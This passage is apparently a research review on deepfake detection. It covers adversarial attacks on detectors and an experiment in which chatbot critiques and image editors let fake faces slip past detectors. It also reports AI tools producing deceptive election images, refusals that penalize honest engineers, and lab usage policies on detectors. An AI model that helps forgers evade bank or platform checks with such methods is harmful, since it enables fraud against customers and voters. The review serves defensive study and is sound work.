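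The most useful result for a defender may be about how to choose which version of a detector to keep. Engineers normally save copies at several points during training and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Alavi tried choosing the copy partly by its performance on voice generators absent from training, both with and without a short version of the filter attack. This reduced the standard detector's error under attack from 47.4% to 18.3%. A detector trained on adaptive filters and chosen the same way had an error of 19.5% under attack, but its error on ordinary speech was 10.5%, compared with 5.1% for the standard detector.

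In this case the attack was useful as a measurement, and nobody had to train the standard detector on attacked speech. It is unclear how much the attack contributed, because the rule averaged it with two other measurements. The comparison also used only three runs of each system, and Alavi has not yet repeated it on the main test sets.

### Improving detectors without attacked training data

Shahjahan and colleagues, at Concordia University in Montreal, set out to make image detectors harder to fool without adversarial training. They began by retesting seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on images that Abdullah and colleagues had released with their 2024 study of content-altering attacks. The best detector, D3, scored 81.9%. The other six scored between 48.7% and 66.0%, and the team describes scores of 50% or below as no better than guessing. One of those six had scored 100% on a standard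 collection.

The attack may not have caused the whole fall. D3 scored only 80.8% on ordinary fakes made with StyleCLIP, an image-editing tool that Abdullah and colleagues also used. It scored between 75.2% and 85.9% on seven sets that the team lists as adversarial. So D3 seems to have had trouble with this kind of picture even without an attack. For the other six detectors, the team compares the new scores with published results on different images, so it is unclear how much of the fall the attack caused.

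The team then modified D3. It already shuffled pieces of the picture, and they added random rotation so that it couldn't rely on the scene as a whole. They also gave it the image's noise as a separate input, along with statistics on how often extreme values occur in the fine detail. Average accuracy over the seven sets rose from 80.1% to 93.4%, and accuracy on the set where D3 had scored 81.9% rose to 97.15%.

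That comparison favors the new version, because its training data included ordinary StyleCLIP fakes, whereas the team tested the original D3 as published. But the new data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since versions with simpler statistics reached only 79% to 85% on the last of those sets.

The team also modified five older detectors, retraining them on ordinary StyleCLIP images as Abdullah and colleagues had done. Under the attack that had generally hurt these detectors most, the loss in detection rate fell from 88.35% to 9.8% for one detector, but only from 72.76% to 58.6% for another. The earlier losses are uncertain for two of the five, because the team couldn't reproduce the 2024 study's results. For one detector and attack, the 2024 figure was 75.76%, but the team measured 26.9%.

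Results against other attacks were weaker. On the noise-based images from Eddoubi and colleagues, the modified D3's average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, rose only from 0.857 to 0.8725. Shahjahan and colleagues had left those images out of their main evaluation because the noise makes them look worse. Their own preliminary attack on the statistics they had added to one of the older detectors cut that detector's detection rate by about 30%.

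### When a defender needs new attack code

Defenders who want to train detectors on attacked images need new attack code less than people usually assume. In the Thales study, such training did little to improve detection of unfamiliar images and sometimes made detection worse. The Concordia team made substantial gains without it.

To measure how well a detector withstands attacks, a defender can often use images that researchers have already attacked and released. The Concordia team did this for its main tests, and BitMind, the company behind *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, ran its own commercial detector on the images from Eddoubi and colleagues. The detector's AUC fell from 0.969 on the unattacked images to 0.695 on the most strongly altered ones. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine images, its detection rate fell from 71% to 11.4%. An AI model could help with such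 tests without producing an attack, by writing code that loads the images, runs the detector and counts the mistakes.

Ready-made images can't show how well a detector will withstand an attacker who has studied it. They were made to fool other detectors, and a new defense may block them but still be vulnerable to a different attack. The Concordia team discovered the 30% loss only by writing an attack for its own defense. The team says in its ethics statement that the work introduces no new attack methods, which fits the main experiments better than this last one. The case for new attack code is strongest when the owner of a defense needs to know whether it survives an attack made for it, but such code would also be especially useful to a forger facing that defense.

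### Testing with less risk

One organization can do much of the attacking by preparing difficult files for many detectors. NIST's 2026 evaluation does this with attacked images of people who don't exist. The organizers also use these synthetic faces to make face swaps, body swaps and changes of context. They check the results with face verification systems to make sure the images reflect the tactics that forgers use. NIST's research protections office has reviewed the project under the rules for research on human subjects.

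This approach avoids making deepfakes of real people, and a team that only wants to test its detector doesn't have to write an attack. But since the original faces are already synthetic, a detector could flag a swapped face because of traces in the original picture and get credit for spotting the swap. The test would need genuine photographs and unswapped synthetic faces for comparison.

NIST has a related program for forensic examiners. Its project page, *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, describes plans to train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones. The test files are to include "dirty" evidence, such as poor surveillance footage and media that social networks have compressed. The planned guidelines call for periodic reassessment against new threats and for tests after every software update to check that it hasn't broken anything. NIST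 is also preparing a kit with sample files and scoring tools so that examiners can learn to build their own tests.

Other organizations distribute test files under restrictions. The *MNW benchmark* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and others, has more than 50,000 items, and its developers argue that test sets must include adversarial examples. According to Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth*, the license covers evaluation only, and the developers don't intend the files for training or commercial use. That helps keep the test fair, because a detector trained on the test files would score too well. A license won't stop a forger who obtains the files, but finished images are less useful for forgery than a program that can alter any image.

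### How quickly a fix reaches a working detector

Finding a weakness in a detector helps a bank's customers only once the bank is running the repaired version. Little published evidence shows how long this takes, and the most detailed account is BitMind's paper about its own product. The company runs a continuous competition in which some participants earn rewards for submitting fakes that fool current detectors, and others for submitting better detectors. New fakes enter the competition within hours.

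The product changes more slowly. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* compares three versions of the image detector, from November 7, 2025, January 11, 2026 and April 15, 2026. On images from recent generators, their AUCs were 0.842, 0.891 and 0.902. The two later versions had trained on other images from the same families of generators, so the improvement is evidence that the company caught up with known generators, not that its detector could handle new ones. When the paper appeared in July, customers were still getting the April version, although BitMind may have kept it in service so that outsiders could check the results.

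A delay of a few months may be tolerable for ordinary new fakes. BitMind tested the April detectors on material made more than two months after the detectors were finished, and they flagged 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos. The tests included no genuine files, so they don't measure false alarms. Smaller detectors may become outdated much faster. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that lightweight detectors did little better than chance on fakes from generators released after the detectors' last update.

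Retraining can be made faster. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes the standard method as retraining on every past generator whenever new ones appear, which is effective but takes a lot of computing time. The incremental updates in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* used about 155 times less computing time than full retraining and preserved performance on earlier generators. The bank would still have to collect and label examples of the fakes that got through, then check that the update hadn't raised the detector's false positive rate. A coding agent could shorten some of that work, but none of these studies measures how much sooner a repaired detector would go into service.

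## Can an explanation of why an image looks fake help someone fix it?

A forger could ask an AI model what looks wrong with a fake picture and then ask it to fix those flaws. Image editors now take instructions in plain language, so this wouldn't require the technical skill that the attacks described so far do. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*. Deepfake detectors missed nearly all of the edited pictures, but they missed almost as many when the researchers left out the critique and just asked for a better picture. A chatbot that refused to explain the flaws might therefore have prevented very little.

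### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues took 100 fake faces from FaceForensics++, 20 from each of five manipulation methods. They first asked ChatGPT and Gemini how to judge whether a face is real, then showed them the pictures and asked for a verdict on each, with reasons. The chatbots named specific flaws and their locations in the picture. The researchers had asked for concrete visual cues in several parts of the image, though they present this detail as unprompted. A vaguer question might have produced a less useful answer.

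The researchers then gave each critique, unedited, to an image editor and asked it to correct the flaws while keeping the person recognizable. For comparison, they used three kinds of request without a critique of the particular picture. The reproduction request was only for the same picture again, and the short request was for a general improvement. The long request covered the flaws that came up most often in the critiques, in the same words for every picture.

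The editors were two versions of Qwen, a model anyone can download, and three paid services that charged 7 to 20 cents a picture: Flux and the image models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The team tried the reproduction request only on Qwen and the critiques only on ChatGPT and Gemini.

The team tested the results with two kinds of detector. Deepfake detectors look for signs that somebody has manipulated a face, and AI-image detectors look for signs that AI generated the picture. For each kind, the team used two detectors from published research and one sold by the company Hive. One of the AI-image research detectors was D3, the detector that the Concordia team modified.

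Each detector scores on its own scale, so the researchers set each detector's thresholds using 1,000 genuine portraits. The strict threshold wrongly flags 1% of those portraits, and the looser one flags 10%.

### What happened to the detection rates

At the strict threshold, the deepfake detectors caught 66% of the original fakes on average. After the fakes were edited based on critiques, the detectors caught 1% of ChatGPT's versions and none of Gemini's. The table shows the share of pictures flagged. "Qwen" here means the newer of the two versions.

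| Editor and request | Deepfake detectors (average), strict | Deepfake detectors (average), looser | Hive's AI-image detector, strict | Hive's AI-image detector, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original fakes) | 66% | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen, reproduction request | 58% | 80% | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen, short request | 2% | 16% | 86% | 98% |
| ChatGPT, short request | 3% | 31% | 29% | 90% |
| ChatGPT, critique | 1% | 22% | 15% | 93% |
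| Gemini, short request | 0% | 4% | 2% | 79% |
| Gemini, critique | 0% | 3% | 9% | 73% |

In the averages, three variants of one research detector count as one. Counting them separately would raise the starting figure from 66% to 72% but wouldn't change the pattern.

The originals were an easy test in some ways. FaceForensics++ dates from 2019, and both research deepfake detectors had trained on it. Its fakes are frames from videos, whereas the genuine portraits came from a collection of high-quality photographs, so the detectors may have flagged some originals partly because the images were of poorer quality. A good modern fake might be detected less often to begin with and have fewer visible flaws for a forger to correct.

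### How much the critique added

The critique request was essentially the short request plus a list of flaws, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of what the critique contributed. With ChatGPT, the average detection rate at the strict threshold was 3% for the short request and 1% for the critique request, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 pictures. With Gemini, the short request had already brought the rate down to zero, so the critique couldn't lower it further.

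The evidence of an effect is stronger at the looser threshold. Hive's deepfake detector caught 65% of ChatGPT's edits after the short request and 50% after the critique. For one of the research detectors, the rate fell from 29% to 17%. Those gaps are slightly larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. A critique may therefore help somewhat against a defender who accepts more false alarms to catch more fakes.

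The long request used the accumulated critiques, but it did no better than the short one. At the strict threshold, the deepfake detectors caught 3% of ChatGPT's edits and 2% of Gemini's. They caught 13% of the newer Qwen model's edits after the long request and 2% after the short one. The researchers suspect that Qwen followed the detailed instructions too literally and left new traces.

Kim and colleagues conclude that reusing the model's critique was the most effective evasion method against nearly all detectors. Their figures for the three AI-image detectors don't fit that conclusion well. At the strict threshold, reusing the critique lowered these detectors' average detection rate from 13% to 10% with ChatGPT, but raised it from 6% to 12% with Gemini.

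The experiment didn't test critiques where they would have had the most room to help. With the short request, the deepfake detectors still caught 10% of the edits from the older Qwen model and 6% of those from Flux, but the team didn't try critiques with either model. It also didn't test people retouching pictures by hand, who might benefit more than a capable image model does from being told where to look.

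It is also unclear why editing worked so well. Asking Qwen to reproduce the picture barely lowered the detection rate, so running an image through a generator isn't always enough to hide a fake. But the researchers didn't repeat that check with ChatGPT or Gemini, and they describe ChatGPT's results as closer to new pictures than to edits. The detectors may have missed those pictures because their training data included no images from that generator.

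The chatbots in this experiment never saw a detector's score. They described flaws they found in the pictures, and nobody checked whether the detectors relied on those flaws. The results are therefore good evidence about the risk of explaining why a picture looks fake, but weak evidence about the risk of explaining why a particular detector missed it. An engineer who asks about mismatched lighting wants to know what one detector misses. That answer could help a forger more, because a general request to improve the picture might not remove the trace that the detector relies on.

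### What the edits left behind

Editing hid the signs of face manipulation but often added signs of AI generation. Before editing, Hive's AI-image detector flagged 18% of the fakes at the looser threshold. Afterward, it flagged 93% of ChatGPT's critique-based edits and 73% of Gemini's. At the strict threshold, it flagged only 15% of ChatGPT's and 9% of Gemini's, so most of the edited pictures scored between the two thresholds.

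A bank could take advantage of this by running both kinds of detector at the looser setting. It would catch most of these edits, but it would also flag at least 10% of genuine photographs, and up to 20% if the two detectors wrongly flagged different pictures. For a bank with a few hundred applicants a day, that might mean asking a few dozen people to visit a branch. A platform with a million uploads would wrongly flag at least 100,000. Some honest customers use AI to retouch their own portraits, and an AI-image detector may flag those too.

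In a smaller test without critiques, the team had ChatGPT edit AI-generated pictures of other subjects using the short request. The share that Hive's AI-image detector caught fell from 83% to 14% at the strict threshold, but only from 94% to 90% at the looser one. A defender's choice of threshold can therefore matter more than whether the forger had a critique.

An impostor's picture must also match the victim's ID, as well as evade the detector. Kim and colleagues used face-comparison services from Amazon and Tencent to check whether each edited picture still showed the same person as the fake it came from. Gemini and Flux usually preserved the person's identity, while ChatGPT did so less often. Edits based on a critique preserved it slightly less well than edits based on the long request. But the comparison was with the unedited fake rather than a genuine photograph of the victim, so it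 doesn't show whether a bank's identity check would accept the edited picture.

### Which requests the models refused

Kim and colleagues report that many AI systems refused requests that openly mentioned getting past deepfake detection, usually before producing anything. The systems generally accepted requests for a critique or for ordinary photo editing. The paper gives no count of refusals, so the size of this difference is unknown. Editing requests sometimes failed after the model had started making the picture, but this happened inconsistently and in fewer than 5% of cases.

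Refusing this way can penalize honest users, because the bank's engineer is likely to mention the detector, while a forger can leave it out and ask for a nicer portrait.

The researchers also ran four sample requests through two commercial safety filters, from OpenAI and Microsoft, and neither flagged any of them. Microsoft's filter also checked 600 pictures, both originals and edits, and gave four a low score for violence and the rest a score of zero. Such filters mainly look for material like sexual images, violence and hate speech. A retouched portrait doesn't fit any of those categories, so the result is weak evidence of how well a filter built for this purpose would work.

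The team sent its requests through the companies' programming interfaces, where each request starts a new conversation. The critique and edit requests therefore arrived separately, and the companies could have connected them only by monitoring across conversations.

The paper discusses several remedies, including limits on editing, visible or invisible marks on the output, and screening uploaded pictures with a deepfake detector. Screening is attractive because the picture still carries its original traces when the user uploads it. In this experiment, the deepfake detectors could have stopped about two-thirds of the fakes before any editing, while wrongly blocking 1% of the genuine portraits. They would probably catch fewer recent deepfakes. Screening would also block people who had a legitimate reason to edit a synthetic portrait.

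Restricting commercial services would not affect models that people run on their own computers. Kim and colleagues argue that commercial chatbots are the greater danger because they are easy to use and produce more realistic pictures. Their results only partly support this. With the short request, the newer Qwen model evaded deepfake detectors at the strict threshold about as well as ChatGPT and Gemini did. A forger who had to evade only those detectors would therefore have lost little if OpenAI and Google had refused every request. The commercial services did have a clear advantage against Hive's AI-image detector, which caught 86% of Qwen's edits but only 29% of ChatGPT's and 2% of Gemini's.

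### Partial refusals in the Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, found other cases where one AI tool refused help that another gave. The center tested AI tools between February and August 2026, with follow-ups in October, by asking them for deceptive images, video and audio about elections. Every tool produced some convincing fakes (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

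Some tools made most of what the testers asked for but left out the incriminating detail. For example, the image tool Runway drew someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Gemini then put the ballots back. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a label marking it as fictional and refused to remove the label, but a faster version removed it.

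In these cases, withholding one detail achieved little because the user already had the rest of the information. A chatbot that withholds a critique from someone with a good image editor is in a similar position. The Hanyang result is the stronger evidence for this because it measures how little difference the missing detail made.

However, image tools can become more restrictive. When the testers repeated their requests in October, ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons instead of realistic pictures, and Ahmed reports that OpenAI had closed the gap between the two versions. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six image generators for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind them. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April,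 though some of the text was garbled.

OpenAI's change suggests that a developer can do more by controlling which images its model makes or edits than by withholding an explanation. But election fraud is easier to recognize from a request than bank fraud, since someone retouching a portrait to fool a bank may ask for the same edits as an ordinary customer.

### How good the explanations are

If explanations do little to help people evade detection, the case for giving them depends on whether they help anyone else. At present, chatbots are often wrong even about whether a picture is real.

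After making their election fakes, the Brennan Center's testers showed them to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the center's August brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognizing AI-made images. They made up stories about the pictures, linked them to real events and credited them as photographs by real people. Norden gave no error rate for this part of the work.

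The same chatbots did much better with text. The six the center tested rejected every false claim about elections, even under repeated questioning. But half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error, according to the center's brief, which Hendrix quotes. So a chatbot can reach the right conclusion and still give reasons that a reader shouldn't repeat.

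NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, did publish error rates for a similar test on video. Its report *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, failed to recognize videos made by OpenAI's generator Sora in 78% to 95% of prompts when the videos had no watermark.

These results look worse than those from Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where general-purpose models caught about half of the fakes. One possible reason is that the benchmark used images that people had already exposed or disclosed as AI-made, while the Brennan Center's images were new. The fact-checker Full Fact found a similar problem with breaking news. It recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months, and most of the models it asked wrongly described an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots gave the right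 answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. So a chatbot's explanation may be least reliable in the first hours after a picture appears, when users most need it.

The Hanyang experiment can't show whether the critiques were accurate, because the researchers asked for them only on pictures they knew to be fake. A chatbot might find just as many "flaws" in a genuine photograph. That mistake would do a forger little harm, since the editor would only correct something that didn't need correcting, but it could lead an ordinary user to accuse somebody of forgery.

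### Who can use an explanation

People need help telling real images from AI-generated ones. In a Microsoft study reported in PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't tell the difference*, participants were right only 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Teaching people what to look for can help them tell real images from fake ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson and made 2,544 judgments. The lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because analysts correctly identified real images 14.2 percentage points more often.

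That matters because bad detection can do serious harm by leading to false accusations. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes a picture of a charred body that circulated at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. Some observers dismissed it as AI-generated. Several experts said it was probably real, but by then the doubts had spread widely.

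A detector that gives only a verdict can make this problem worse. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five popular detection tools, which called authentic images AI-generated 13.33% of the time. One tool did so 40% of the time. A user can't tell from a verdict alone which flags are mistakes, but a reason at least gives them something to check.

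Professional fact-checkers are best placed to do that checking. Researchers quoted in AFP's *AI's blind spot* (2025) say AI models can help fact-checkers work out where a photograph was taken and spot visual clues, but can't replace trained people. A fact-checker can compare a suggested location with maps and other photographs, and drop it if it doesn't fit. Someone who has just seen a shocking picture on a phone is less likely to do this, and may take a confidently worded explanation as proof.

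Kamali and colleagues tested a general lesson rather than explanations of individual pictures. NewsGuard, Full Fact and the Brennan Center graded the chatbots' answers but didn't test users' judgment. None of these tests measured how much a chatbot's critique of a particular picture helps the person who asked for it, so the benefit of detailed critiques is about as uncertain as the extra risk.

### Reasons that are harder to edit away

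An explanation can rest on a fact about the world rather than on flaws in the picture. Kimi K3's explanation, for example, relied on the fact that the Hollywood sign had survived. A reader can look that fact up, and retouching the picture wouldn't change it. The same applies to information about who posted a picture first, or whether other photographs of the scene agree with it.

A chatbot can also look for a provenance mark. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August, requires such marks on images from large AI providers. Norden told Hendrix that, of the chatbots the center tested after that date, only Gemini used an image's metadata, and that this improved its performance. Gemini also became more careful about its conclusions, reporting whether the metadata identified the image as AI-generated and advising the user to consult other sources.

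This kind of answer helps a forger less than a critique does. The forger learns that the file carries a mark, and may try to remove it, but gets no advice on making the face more convincing. If a fake has no mark, the answer still shouldn't mislead the user, as long as the chatbot explains that a missing mark proves nothing.

Most chatbots don't yet give such answers. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most of them weren't looking for the required labels. Norden pointed out that one company's tool may not be able to read another's marks, because the law doesn't require a common format. Users can use the companies' own detection tools instead, but Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies and concluded that those tools need work too.

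## What do the laboratories' rules and the law already say?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions deepfake detectors in its usage policy. Both allow ordinary programming and ban fraud, so a bank may use their models to build a detector, but an impostor may not use them to get past it. Most requests in between fall under clauses written for other problems, such as hacking, election interference or the copying of AI models. The law is no more specific. New rules in California and the European Union require developers to mark what their generators produce but don't address what a model may tell someone about a detector.

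Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on November 20. Each company also has a document on how its models should behave. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on October 29.

### Building a detector

A bank that asks Claude for a program to screen selfies breaks no rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* restricts how people use its products but doesn't exclude any industry outright. Its surveillance section, the most likely place for a ban on analyzing faces, exempts analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a financial account. It also exempts content moderation and journalism, which account for most of what platforms and newsrooms do with detectors.

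The rules are less clear for police work. Anthropic bans using its products to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including decisions to investigate or prosecute. Using Claude to help write a detector is probably acceptable, because the detector is a separate program. Asking Claude whether a video in a criminal case is fake comes closer to the ban, although the policy exempts legal research and analysis by courts and law enforcement agencies. OpenAI must review and approve any use of its products for law enforcement, so a police laboratory would have to ask before using GPT to build a detector, even though NIST is encouraging forensic examiners to learn this kind of work.

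Both companies also restrict what a customer may let a model decide alone. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including finance, so a bank that let GPT reject applicants on its own would probably break OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's list of high-risk decisions includes loans and insurance claims but not opening a bank account. If an insurer used Claude to reject a claim because the photographs looked doctored, a qualified person would have to review the decision first, and the insurer would have to tell the claimant that it had used AI.

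The rules on training data may cause builders more trouble. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without authorization. That wording covers any AI model, even a deepfake detector that doesn't copy Claude, although Anthropic's two examples, "model scraping" and "model distillation", both refer to copying a model's abilities. If the bank's engineers asked Claude to label 10,000 selfies as genuine or fake, with a reason for each, and then trained a detector on the labels, they would need Anthropic's permission under a literal reading of the clause.

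Code is probably different because, although a training script is also an output, the detector learns from the images that the script loads. Anthropic doesn't state this distinction explicitly, so a cautious company might ask before relying on it.

OpenAI's version of the rule is longer and, for most builders, more permissive. It covers labels, scores, rankings and the selection of training data, but only for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". A selfie detector doesn't replace ChatGPT, and OpenAI also permits research, software development and benchmarking within those limits, so a team could apparently train a detector on pictures made with ChatGPT. Such pictures are useful because detectors need examples from new generators.

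The wording of OpenAI's clause might cover a commercial detector for AI-made images in general, though it seems unlikely that OpenAI intended this. California now requires large providers to offer their own detection tools, and a commercial detector could count as an alternative to OpenAI's tool.

### Attacking a detector

Anthropic's rules on hacking come closest to a rule on adversarial testing. They forbid users to find or exploit vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorization, or to bypass security controls such as authentication systems. A bank's selfie check is an authentication system, and a detector inside it is part of the control. The policy therefore bans an outsider from using Claude to help get a picture past that check, whatever the motive.

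The same section exempts research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or operates, or whose owner has given permission. The bank's own engineers fit this description well. The section also exempts work within an authorized bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

Anthropic had conventional hacking in mind when it introduced these rules. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained the new section as a response to malware, cyberattacks and other abuse by increasingly capable agents. A detector that misjudges a picture has no bug in the usual sense, because its code is running as intended. Most security researchers would still call the weakness a vulnerability, and the exemption makes sense only if "vulnerability" means the same thing there as it does in the ban.

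But ownership of the system is a poor way to tell engineers from forgers. Anyone can download an open-source detector and run it on a laptop, which makes them the operator of the system they attack. An attack developed on that copy may also work on a bank's detector, especially if the two detectors are similar. The forger's purpose already violates Anthropic's ban on fraud, but the request may look the same as one from a student running an experiment.

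The section on fraud also bans actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A social network's deepfake detector is plausibly a guardrail. This section has no exemption for research, and the exemption for security testing applies only to the section on computer systems. It would be strange to call a test circumvention if the network had commissioned it. A university team that tested the detector without asking would have a weaker case, even if it planned to publish the results and warn the network.

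The current policy would probably forbid Claude's users to repeat Eddoubi and colleagues' test of a commercial detection service without the service's consent. Independent researchers would then need permission from the companies whose products they wanted to check.

Anthropic also forbids users to build or improve tools "designed to" enable deceptive campaigns, including large-scale impersonation. This rule is in a section the company added in October, after finding state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company already prohibited this activity in rules scattered across several sections. The new section clearly covers an evasion program built for a propaganda network, but probably not the same program built to produce a benchmark, because the clause depends on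 what the tool is for.

OpenAI has no clause about other platforms' guardrails. It forbids users to breach another person's system or to circumvent "our safeguards", meaning OpenAI's. It also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without saying whose systems it means. The phrase may refer only to tests of OpenAI's models, since it stands next to the ban on circumventing OpenAI's safeguards. On a wider reading, it covers tests of anybody's system that the owner hasn't requested. The university team would break the rule on that reading, but a bank testing its own detector would not.

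Researchers can sometimes get exceptions. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards through programs for certain fields. It gives cybersecurity and the life sciences as examples but doesn't mention synthetic media. Testing a bank's identity check might qualify as cybersecurity work, but testing whether a newsroom's detector catches altered photographs is less clearly so. OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions to its policies case by case, based on who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. Its one example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A small research group could apply, but nothing in either policy suggests that the companies expect requests about detectors.

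### Making deepfakes for a test

Adversarial testing also requires fakes, and the rules on making them are separate from the rules on attacking detectors. A model that can't generate pictures can still write the code to run a face-swapping program.

Anthropic forbids impersonating real people to mislead an audience about where content came from. The policy exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but doesn't mention research. A test collection that never leaves the laboratory has no audience to mislead, so this ban arguably doesn't apply. Another clause may still apply, because it forbids creating misleading information about a person as well as spreading it. A realistic fake video of a politician taking a bribe might violate that clause even if it were never shared.

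Anthropic's election rules ban material that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". This wording implies that the clause allows labeled fakes. Researchers normally label every file in a test collection because they score the detector against the labels. But if the files later circulated without their labels, they would no longer be disclosed as synthetic.

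OpenAI forbids using a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A bank can comply by getting its employees' permission to use their faces. Complying is harder for a team studying political deepfakes, because a good test example has to pass as real and few heads of government will consent. NIST's approach of starting with faces of people who don't exist avoids most of these difficulties.

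The rules on sexual deepfakes are tighter. Anthropic bans non-consensual intimate imagery and tools designed to produce it, while OpenAI bans non-consensual intimate content. Neither company's usage policy makes an exception for people building detectors, so a team that wants to catch this material has to get its training examples some other way. This makes defenders' work harder, but the pictures can harm the person shown if they leak.

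### How Anthropic tells Claude to weigh an explanation

Neither usage policy addresses explaining a detector's mistake. In the lighting example, the engineer breaks no rule by asking why the detector accepted a synthetic portrait as real. The forger is planning fraud, which both companies ban, but the ban doesn't settle how the model should reply when it can't tell the forger from the engineer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves most such decisions to judgment. Its few absolute limits cover extreme cases, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, and none concerns detectors. Otherwise, Claude is supposed to weigh the value of an answer against its likely harm. This includes considering how probable the harm is given the plausible reasons for asking, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. Claude should also consider how much its help adds to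 what is freely available, and whether it is giving general information or step-by-step instructions.

These considerations favor answering general questions about detectors, since most of what Claude could say is already published. They give less support to diagnosing one bank's detector, because the harm could fall on customers who never agreed to the risk. The possible loss is mostly financial and often reversible, unlike the harm in the mass-casualty cases. But a fraud victim may not get the money back, and a convincing fake in an election could affect far more people.

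The constitution also treats an unhelpful answer as a downside in itself, which makes a blanket refusal to discuss detector failures hard to defend. But it sets no numerical limit on how much Claude may help people evade detectors. Claude is supposed to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message, but careful readers could still disagree about the lighting example.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec adds

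OpenAI's older Model Spec, in the version of October 27, 2025, had more specific rules for information with both harmful and legitimate uses (OpenAI, 2025). Models should give neutral facts without detailed instructions, calculations or "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". Under these rules, a model could say that many detectors struggle with compressed images. Telling a user which flaw in deepfakes a particular detector relies on looks more like a strategic insight, at least if the detector protects a bank.

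Applied strictly, this rule would work against the engineer, because the 2025 text allowed very few exceptions for restricted content and a legitimate research purpose wasn't one of them. However, the rule's examples concern bombs, illegal drugs and dangerous pathogens, so OpenAI may not have meant it to cover a comment on the lighting in a portrait. The text doesn't define the limits of the category.

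Another rule let the model transform or analyze material that the user had supplied, even if the result would otherwise be restricted. OpenAI reasoned that a person who already has the material gains little when a model translates, summarizes or classifies it. This reasoning applies well to a moderator who uploads a picture and asks whether it is synthetic, but less well to a user who asks why a detector missed a picture, because the user doesn't already have that explanation.

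The rule covered part of this problem. It forbade the model from adding missing dangerous details or correcting instructions meant for illicit activity. The model would have had to refuse to help improve a portrait for a user who described a plan to deceive a bank, but it could normally have described flaws in the same portrait for a user who mentioned no such plan.

The 2025 version also required the model to refuse if the user revealed an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another conversation. If the purpose was unclear and no other rule barred the answer, the model was to assume good intentions and help. It was never supposed to ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse.

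In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given size should get the answer with a brief safety note, but not if the user wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. By the same reasoning, a model should not refuse a question just because it mentions a deepfake detector or asks in general terms how people evade one. An OpenAI model that refused the bank engineer's question only because it contained the word "evade" would have violated OpenAI's guidance.

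OpenAI acknowledged in its commentary that spam and scams are hard to prevent through the model's behavior because the harm depends on what someone does with the output. The company said it handled such violations mainly at the system level, which can include monitoring accounts and blocking particular requests.

### Did the 2025 rules survive the October revision?

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. The foreseeable consequences of diagnosing a detector include both better defenses and better forgeries, so this principle alone doesn't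 determine whether a model should help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The highest-level prohibitions are unchanged, and the model ranks conflicting instructions in fundamentally the same order. The rules on dual-use information and user-supplied content therefore probably survive in some form, but their wording may have changed, so a developer shouldn't assume the 2025 sentences are current.

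In the new version, OpenAI puts more emphasis on context and tells its models to use earlier conversations and stored memories as evidence of what a person wants. A model with access to its earlier critique of a fake face could better interpret a later request to fix that face, but ChatGPT's memory might not have linked the separate requests that Kim and colleagues sent.

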